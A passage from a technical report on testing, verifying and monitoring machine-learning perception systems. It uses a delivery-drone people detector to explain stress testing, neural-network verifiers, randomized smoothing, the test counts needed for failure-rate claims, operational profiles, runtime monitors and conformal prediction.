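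The researchers then changed the collision-avoidance system to turn left instead of right. A search program that had caused collisions in 68 of the 100 cases with the old system caused them in only 19 with the new one. After further training with both versions, the program caused collisions in 55% of cases with either one. Much of the apparent improvement came from the program having adapted to the old system. A manufacturer that updates its model and reruns last year's stress tests could likewise overestimate how much safer the new version is.

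Using more than one search method helps find failures. Sitorus and colleagues compared three methods, and in one traffic case two of them found no collision, while the third caused one with a sharp turn. Each training run took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores.

Guided search also did better in other recent experiments. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) compared it with random testing in three environments, with a budget of 150,000 test cases, and found that guided search produced a higher failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested methods for detecting weaknesses planted in a simulated question-answering system. Methods that chose each test based on earlier answers detected the weaknesses much better than tests fixed in advance, but the more adaptive methods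 needed substantially more observations. Because these searches concentrate on cases likely to fail, their raw failure rates are a poor guide to how often a system fails in ordinary use.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the output meets the condition for every permitted input or to find an input for which it doesn't. If it can do neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

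The leading tools work by calculating bounds. Suppose a brightness *x* can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two parts of a tiny network each pass on *x*, and the final score is the first part minus the second, plus 0.1. A positive score means "person". The score is always 0.1, but a program that bounds each part separately doesn't account for the two being equal. It calculates that their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and the score between −0.1 and 0.3, so it can't rule out a miss. If it splits the range of *x* into four equal pieces, the difference within each piece is at most 0.05 either way. The score is then at least 0.05 in every piece, which proves that the network outputs "person" across the whole range.

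Splitting takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of five inputs into four gives 1,024 pieces, but doing the same for 10,000 pixels gives a number with more than 6,000 digits. For pictures, many tools therefore split on whether particular neurons are active, and use optimisation to tighten the bounds.

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. In 2017, researchers published ten properties the networks should have. Checking a property on one network originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. A proof covers every encounter within the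 stated ranges, which no number of simulated flights could do. But it applies only to the network, not to the sensors that supply its inputs or the pilot who acts on its advice.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

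Almost a third of the competition's problems came from one set, which uses networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, so the winner's 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. Size alone no longer rules out a proof. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. In a set of 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples for up to 36 and proved no properties.

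Two other sets are closer to the delivery drone's task. One tests whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object after small changes to the picture. The winner proved 66 of 72 cases, but the pictures were only 52 pixels wide and 52 high. A high-definition video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The other set moves or turns the camera. The winner settled 99 of 100 problems, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that rate, covering one metre of flight in front of a single scene would take 50,000 proofs. For systems that label every pixel of a high-resolution picture, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) finds that formal methods either do not scale or give bounds too loose to be useful.

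Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the ordinary pictures correctly, and provably classified 66.0% correctly when every colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true figure lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, provably classified 35.5% correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 57.2%, which would be too low for a drone that has to recognise people.

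Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen programs in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Wrong proofs can be hard to spot. For a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image model, the designers had removed every problem in which their own search found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner proved 123. No other tool found a counterexample, but a program that answered "proved" every time could have scored as well as ACT.

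Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that people could exploit errors in earlier certification programs. They also wrote a certification program and proved its code correct. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) offers another kind of guarantee, which treats the model as a black box. The developer adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote and not to the original model. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability of the most common answer and *p*B that of the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than *R* can alter the result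 of the vote, where:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 0.99 it gives 2.326, and for 0.01 it gives −2.326. If *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, then *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two answers, with 99% of the cloud on the first answer's side. That boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16. Changing the picture moves the whole cloud, and the first answer keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. The 2019 paper proves that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

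To measure the distance, the developer squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black is a change of 1, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1.16, but turning two black is a change of 1.41, which exceeds it. If the change is spread evenly over a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel can change by up to 0.0116, or about 3 steps out of 255.

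Developers must estimate the probabilities by sampling. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), the original work used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if the model gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the developer can claim only that *p*A is at least 0.99993, which limits *R* to about 1.9 when *σ* is 0.5. More noise would raise that limit but also make people harder to detect. If the drone's detector takes a millisecond per copy, one certificate takes 100 seconds. The manufacturer could certify test pictures in advance, but the drone could not certify each new picture in flight.

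### Whether a proof about pixels covers fog

Fog changes every pixel. Suppose half the pixels in the 100-by-100 picture have a brightness of 0.2 and half 0.8, and fog replaces 20% of the light from each with a uniform grey of 0.5. Each pixel's brightness then changes by 20% of 0.3, which is 0.06, and the total distance is 0.06 × 100 = 6. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers only fog that replaces up to about 4% of the light, which an operator would hardly notice.

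*DeepCert* (2021), a method from the University of York, avoids this problem by describing haze, blur or a change of contrast directly. In the example above, the only variable is the share of light that the fog replaces. A verifier can check every value from 0 to 30% instead of every possible change to 10,000 pixels. The proof applies to the equation for fog, which may not match real weather. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and can leave water on the lens.

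*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that simple equations often can't describe changes in the weather. It proposes training a second neural network to produce realistic changes and including that network in the proof. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the second network's imitation of real changes. In a simple example from the 2026 competition, a network slants handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 problems. Weather is much harder to imitate, and an engineer would still need real foggy pictures to check the imitation.

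Like coverage measures, stress tests and proofs miss any condition that nobody specified. If nobody photographed a person lying in snow, the manufacturer has no such picture to add fog to and none on which to certify the model. Adaptive stress testing can combine disturbances in ways its designers didn't expect, but it can only use disturbances that the simulator includes.

Many of these proofs also show only that a model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the detector already misses a sunbather, a proof might show that it will still miss them at any brightness within the permitted range.

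### Proofs about whole systems

Some researchers hope to prove that whole AI systems are safe. In 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the system will keep to them. The main argument for it is that a proof would rule out rare catastrophes that tests can miss, wherever the model of the world is accurate. Small examples already exist. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools must determine whether a neural network keeps a simulated four-rotor drone stable throughout a given range of states. The two best tools settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Vibecheck's result also suggests that AI could make good verifiers much cheaper to build.

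Critics doubt that this can work for systems that learn from data and operate in open environments. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods cannot provide such guarantees, because verification scales badly, learned components have no full specification, and their failures are too easy to find for anyone to assume they are perfect. It proposes statistical guarantees instead, which engineers would carry over from each component to the whole system. The proofs for a network with 138 million parameters weaken the objection about scale, but the lack of a specification is still a serious problem. Even the proof about the four-rotor drone relies on a second neural network that only approximates how the aircraft moves. For the delivery drone, an engineer can write down "never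 descend below 20 metres" and try to prove that the flight controller follows it. There is no such rule for recognising people, so evidence that the detector is safe will have to come mainly from tests.

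## What failure-free testing can show about failure rates

Suppose the delivery drone's manufacturer wants to claim that its detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000. In 100 test flights, each over one person, the detector finds everyone. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a detector that missed one person in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of doing the same. The manufacturer needs to know how many flights without a miss would be enough to support the claim.

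### The number of trials

A detector that misses each person with probability *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of finding *n* people in a row. The tester chooses a small probability *α* of passing a detector that is only just bad enough to break the claim, and sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to it. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* = ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *α* = 5%, this is −2.9957 / −0.000100005, or about 29,960 flights. At this *α*, the answer is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

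Engineers call this 95% confidence. It means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The chance that the system is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

If the detector misses one person, the manufacturer can still make the claim after a longer test. The chance of at most one miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at about 47,400 flights. But the manufacturer has to choose the longer test in advance. If it plans 29,960 flights and adds 17,440 only when it sees a miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit can pass in two ways, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

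The shorter test can also fail good detectors. A detector that misses one person in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,960 flights without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula for tests that allow some failures. By that formula, the manufacturer needs about 200,000 flights, with about a dozen misses allowed, to give this detector an 80% chance of passing while keeping a bad detector's chance to at most 5%.

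### What the formula assumes

The calculation treats the trials as independent, the system as unchanged, and the tests as a fair sample of real use.

A camera taking 30 pictures a second would collect 29,960 pictures in 17 minutes, but if they all show the same man on the same lawn, they amount to little more than one trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by the software as a trial instead of each camera sample, and accept that successive decisions may still be linked. Separate flights can be linked too. Suppose the manufacturer makes 100 flights on each of 300 afternoons. If the light on an afternoon entirely determined whether the detector worked, those 30,000 flights would count as only 300 trials, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100.

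The system must also stay the same throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If the manufacturer retrains the detector after a miss, the earlier flights no longer count in this formula, even if the new version is probably better.

Somebody is at the drop point in only one in 100 of the drone's deliveries, so the manufacturer would need about three million ordinary deliveries for the drone to encounter 29,960 people. It will probably pay people to stand in gardens instead. These testers are unlikely to be a fair sample, because they know that a drone is coming and few of them will be asleep under a blanket.

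### Very rare failures

Tests of this size are feasible for a claim of 1 in 10,000, but some systems have to be far more reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the US requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for civil aircraft. Even a system that only just met this requirement would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

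Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If one copy is tested, the wait is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years.

They also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug as it appeared, and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs left by then would very rarely cause a failure.

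Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has no prior knowledge of a system and has seen it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that the system will survive another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore see a billion such hours first, or start with strong beliefs from some other source.

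They concluded that engineers should avoid designs that need such reliability from software. UK nuclear guidance of the time did this by never assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 good tests without a failure can support that figure.

The best-known calculation for cars comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US traffic killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, they set *p* to 0.0000000109 and *α* to 5%:

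*n* = 2.9957 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, covers 21.9 million miles a year. It would have to drive for about 12.5 years without a single death just to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20% better, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same fleet.

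Testing the rate of more common events takes much less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, based on reported injuries. The death rate won't necessarily fall with the injury rate, though, because fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that cause minor injuries.

Philip Koopman writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate the miles driven before it. With weekly updates, the RAND fleet would go through about 650 versions in 12.5 years. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human benchmark, such as an average that includes roads more dangerous than those their own cars use.

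### Building an operational profile

To draw a fair sample, the manufacturer needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. An operational design domain (ODD) normally states only which situations the system may meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026, proposes a way to add the frequencies.

The modeller first lists the things that can appear and their attributes, and divides each attribute into classes. Wind, for example, might be calm, weak, moderate or strong. The modeller then gives each class an overall frequency, perhaps from weather records. This is manageable because the modeller can look up one attribute at a time.

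This is difficult because attributes depend on one another. Suppose it snows during 10% of the drone's deliveries and 30% take place in cold weather. If the modeller treated the two as independent, 7% of the tests would have snow in warm weather. The modeller adds a rule that snow falls only in the cold, and a program finds combinations that obey the rule and match both percentages: 10% cold with snow, 20% cold without snow and 70% warm without snow.

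A formula and a noise setting describe looser relationships. Temperature, for instance, might follow a curve over the day, with some scatter around it. The program searches for the set of combinations closest to the curve that preserves the overall frequencies, then adds the chosen amount of scatter. It stores the result as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each choice depends on earlier ones.

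To create a test, the program picks a class for every attribute according to these probabilities, then a specific value within each class. For example, if the class for train speed is "fast", from 50 to 150 kilometres per hour, the program might pick 87. A simulator can turn the resulting list of values into a scene.

Each class should be narrow enough that the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within it. According to the paper, this is hardly possible to arrange systematically. To divide sun height correctly, the drone's manufacturer would already have to know the angles at which the detector starts to miss people, but it is running the tests to find those angles.

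The published example is a simplified railway with tracks, signals, weather, a train and cars on two crossing roads. It leaves out dependence between the vehicles, so the cars do not slow down as they approach the railway. The paper reports earlier experiments in which even rough frequencies gave much better estimates than choosing combinations evenly, as pairwise testing does. It leaves a thorough trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods for future work, so there is little evidence so far about how closely such a model can predict failure rates in service.

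### When real use differs from the profile

A perfect test record can hide a large error in the profile. Suppose that 2% of the drone's 29,960 test flights, about 600, were in low sun, and that the detector missed nobody on any flight. By the same formula, those 600 flights rule out only low-sun miss rates above about 0.5%. If the true low-sun rate were 0.5% and the detector never missed anyone in other conditions, its overall miss rate would be 2% × 0.5%, or 1 in 10,000.

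A customer in northern Norway might have 40% of its encounters in low sun. Its overall rate would then be 40% × 0.5%, or 1 in 500, which is twenty times the limit.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests reusing old test results by weighting each class by its share of real use. This corrects a failure-rate estimate based on observed failures, as long as the tests included every class that matters. It helps less when the tests produced no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the weights. The manufacturer also has to recalculate its confidence, which for the Norwegian customer depends mostly on the 600 low-sun flights.

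Even with an accurate profile, an average failure rate can hide a higher risk to one group. In the paper's railway example, a detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the detector passes, although dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. The paper concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately.

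### Ways to need fewer tests

#### Narrowing the claim

Restricting the drone to high sun makes a fair sample easier to collect and a miss less likely. It does not reduce the number of flights the formula requires, because the formula has no term for the size of the domain. To reduce that number, the manufacturer has to loosen the requirement the detector must meet.

Suppose the drone may lower a parcel onto somebody at most once in a million deliveries. Testing that directly would take about three million deliveries. But if somebody is at the drop point in one delivery in 100, and the operator overlooks one in ten of the detector's misses, the detector can miss one person in 1,000 and still meet the limit. Testing that takes about 3,000 flights over people.

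The saving comes from the other two figures, but low sun can make the operator and the detector fail together, as in the drone's fault tree. The manufacturer has to test both on the same flights to find out how often that happens.

#### Simulation

A simulator can run a million deliveries overnight and include simulated people in places where a real tester would be in danger. Before relying on it, the manufacturer should measure its credibility, for example by recreating real flights in the simulator and counting how often the detector's output differs from its output on the real flight.

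That comparison limits what the simulator can show. If the manufacturer recreates 3,000 real flights and finds no disagreement, the detector could still work in simulation but fail in reality on one flight in 1,000. Even a billion perfect simulated deliveries could not then rule out a real miss rate of 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 matched real flights, which is the number it hoped to avoid by using the simulator.

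It can do better if it has independent reasons to trust the simulator for a particular effect. Simulated changes in altitude, which depend only on geometry, deserve more trust than simulated glare.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference in frequency. Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of real encounters. The manufacturer runs 2,000 test flights, half of them in low sun, and the detector misses ten people, all in low sun. The low-sun miss rate is about 1%, which contributes 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall miss rate. An ordinary sample of 2,000 flights would include only about 20 in low sun and would probably show no misses.

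The correction depends on the 1% figure being right. According to Salako and Muhammad, methods that speed up testing in this way typically need detailed records, validated models or a full set of prior assumptions. The method also leaves fewer test flights for conditions that look easy. In the example, 1,000 flights in higher sun without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of about 0.3% there, which is thirty times the limit. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure a known danger, but it provides little evidence that there are no others.

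#### Counting earlier evidence

A Bayesian calculation combines test results with what the assessor believed beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common version that first treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *f* failures in *n* trials, the estimated failure probability is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 29,960 flights without a failure give an estimate of about 1 in 30,000 per flight.

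Zhao and colleagues object that nobody holds such a complete set of beliefs, and that its details strongly affect the conclusion when there are few or no failures. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to specify much less. For example, the assessor might be 80% confident, from design reviews and earlier products, that the detector misses at most one person in 100,000. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

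Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal *ε*, and let *p* be the higher limit that the manufacturer wants to claim. After *n* trials without a failure, the least favourable case puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and everything else just above *p*. The confidence that the rate is below *p* is then:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *ε* = 1 in 100,000 and *p* = 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% takes the following number of flights:

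| Prior confidence that the detector meets the goal | Flights needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The number of flights needed depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs more flights than the ordinary formula requires, while one who starts with 95% needs none. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a stop. Prior confidence is much harder to justify for a learned detector.

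A company's good track record gives only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all of a company's *m* previous products met their goals, an assessor with no other information should give the next one a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) of meeting its own. Eight successes would justify 90%, but only if the new product is similar to the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of similarity for software. The company would also need strong evidence that the previous eight had met their goals.

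Salako and Muhammad studied records that show how often a classifier failed but not whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that even conservative use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The drone's manufacturer should record false alarms and misses separately, since a false alarm means a lost delivery but a miss can injure somebody.

Evidence from one place may be partly relevant in another, so *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting it at a reduced weight rather than discarding it or counting it in full. If a drone has made 20,000 perfect deliveries in villages, and the assessor gives each a weight of 0.3 for use in a city, they count as 6,000. Stating the weight lets an inspector see the assessor's judgement and ask for the reasons behind it. But if city windows cause glare that no village has,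 even 0.3 may be far too high.

### Why splitting the domain takes more tests

A manufacturer that divides its ODD into micro-ODDs, each with its own safety claim, will usually need more tests in total. Suppose it divides the drone's domain into ten equally common parts and claims a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 for each. A flight over grass no longer counts towards the claim for snow, so each part needs its own 29,960 flights, or 299,600 altogether.

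If the manufacturer spreads 29,960 perfect flights evenly across the ten parts, each part gets 2,996, which supports a claim of only about 1 in 1,000 for that part. The claim of 1 in 10,000 still holds for the whole domain if customers also spread their flights evenly across the parts.

Testing ten claims also gives a bad detector ten chances to pass by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the manufacturer can allow each claim a 0.5% chance, which raises the requirement to about 53,000 flights per part and 530,000 in total. The manufacturer could reduce that total by showing that some parts are alike, so that flights in one count towards another, but this is hard to show for a learned detector without testing both parts.

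## Monitoring conditions during use and switching to a fallback

To follow its rule against flying in rain, the drone must be able to detect a shower that starts halfway through a delivery and respond to it. Engineers call a component that checks for such changes during use a runtime monitor.

A monitor can measure the declared conditions directly, for example with a rain sensor. It can look for inputs unlike those in the training data, such as an oddly blurred picture. It can also check each proposed action against a fixed rule and block any that break it, such as a command to descend below 20 metres. These checks catch different problems. For example, a wet lens can blur the picture on a dry day, when a rain sensor would detect nothing.

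### Measuring the declared conditions

Direct measurement works best for conditions such as the sun's height, which the drone can check with almost no false alarms. Altitude is harder, because satellite navigation gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, and the monitor needs a terrain map to convert that into height above the ground. Sensors and their software can also be wrong. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The system would then treat a reading of 35°C as 35°F, which is just above freezing.

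The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried direct monitoring on a task much like the delivery drone's, in which a camera on an air taxi has to detect people on the landing site. Its researchers presented the work in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023). Torens, Jünger and colleagues give a longer account in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025).

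The researchers used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the detector's ODD was narrower. It covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of at most 10 metres per second, and camera angles within 10 degrees of the normal downward angle, all inside a mapped part of the airfield. In several of the twelve flights, the researchers deliberately broke these limits, for example by flying at 10 and 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

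They then labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 pictures. Across the whole sample, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In the pictures taken inside the ODD, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

As a group, the limits separated good conditions from bad ones, but the comparison does not show which one mattered most. The detector still missed 13% of the mannequins even when conditions were within every limit. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights could not test whether the drone would react in time.

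On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so only a check on the images could reveal the problem. Brightness, colour saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) were close to normal. But a measure of how many sharp edges an image contains stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on flights inside the operational design domain (ODD). A single threshold on that measure would have caught the fault, but only because someone had thought to measure edges.

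*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a framework, still under development, that would use the same formal description of the ODD to generate test scenarios and to run the monitor. This would prevent a manufacturer from testing one set of limits and enforcing another.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs usually give each picture a score and reject it if the score passes a threshold. The score might reflect how unsure the model is, or how far the picture lies from the training pictures in the model's internal representation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is the same as unfamiliarity. A model may be unsure about a half-hidden person, even though it has seen thousands of people, and quite sure about an object it has never seen. They also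 argue that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors.

Recent tests show that detectors can accept many unfamiliar pictures. Researchers often set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* with 655 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. All 655 were mislabelled and showed something outside every category, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of them. These photographs are unusually hard cases, since the people who built the collection had also put them in the wrong categories.

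Even with easier pictures, a manufacturer can choose the wrong detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 collections of pictures. Each detector accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar pictures on at least one collection, and the ranking changed from one collection to the next. Some detectors measure how well a picture matches its best label, and others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. On photographs of birds, a detector of the first type accepted about 2% of unfamiliar pictures and one of the second type accepted 23%, but on ImageNet the second type did better. A manufacturer therefore has to test candidate detectors on its own pictures instead of picking one from a leaderboard.

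The drone's manufacturer also cares more about whether the detector will miss somebody in a picture than about whether the picture is unfamiliar. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how well monitors predict such misses, using a common object detector and ordinary photographs of people. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a picture where the detector missed someone as more suspicious than one where it missed no one, so guessing would score 50%. Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs scored between 52% and 54%. A monitor they trained on the object detector's failures, with help from a second vision model, scored 93%.

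With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the object detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all pictures. The gain was much smaller on pictures unlike the training data. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted pictures, compared with 66.1% in all pictures. A monitor that learns from past failures seems to be the better choice inside the operational design domain, but it needs many labelled failures, and it too gets worse as conditions change.

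Combining monitors helps less than one might hope. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports a test in which the model made mistakes on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic runway pictures. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD. Another compared each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training pictures. The third compared activity inside the network with its activity during correct detections. The shares below are calculated from the paper's results.

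| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Share of the model's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% |
| Picture statistics | 19.1% | 20% |
| Activity inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

If a monitor rejected pictures at random, the share of mistakes it caught would be about the same as the share of pictures it rejected. The first two monitors hardly beat chance here, and the last one did about twice as well. With all three running, the model was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures they accepted.

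The monitor based on picture statistics did better on some deliberately damaged pictures, but its results varied. With light random noise, it caught every mistake by rejecting 99.8% of the pictures. With a medium frosted blur, it caught only about 15% of the mistakes. These simple monitors were chosen to illustrate the idea, and the paper concludes that such monitors reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use.

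### What conformal prediction guarantees

None of these thresholds comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction is a method that provides one, by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. If *α* is the error rate the developer will accept, then:

probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − *α*

Suppose the manufacturer keeps back 99 labelled pictures. For each one, it calculates a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, and it uses the 95th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new picture, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new picture resembles the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The right answer therefore has a 95% chance of scoring among the lowest 95 and being in the set. The drone would release its parcel only when the set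 contains "clear ground" and nothing else.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the guarantee holds only on average. Somebody is at the drop point in one delivery in 100, so a useless system that always answered "clear ground" would be right 99% of the time and would meet a 95% guarantee. To avoid this, the manufacturer can calculate the guarantee from only pictures with people in them. But to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 such pictures. With fewer, the method has to include both answers every time, so the drone never delivers anything.

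The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as every reordering of the data being equally probable. Pictures drawn at random from the same season and gardens meet this condition. Adding a winter picture to 99 summer ones violates it, because the winter picture always comes last.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives a weaker bound for data that arrive in sequence, subtracting error terms from 1 − *α* to account for the lack of exchangeability. If those terms came to 4 percentage points, a 95% guarantee would become 91%. The developer still has to show that the terms are that small, which is hardest when conditions change unexpectedly. Conformal prediction therefore works well for setting a threshold within known conditions but is poor at detecting when the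 drone has left them.

### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose the drone is outside its limits in 0.1% of deliveries. A monitor catches 95% of these cases and has a 5% false-alarm rate, which is much better than the picture checks above. In 100,000 deliveries, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
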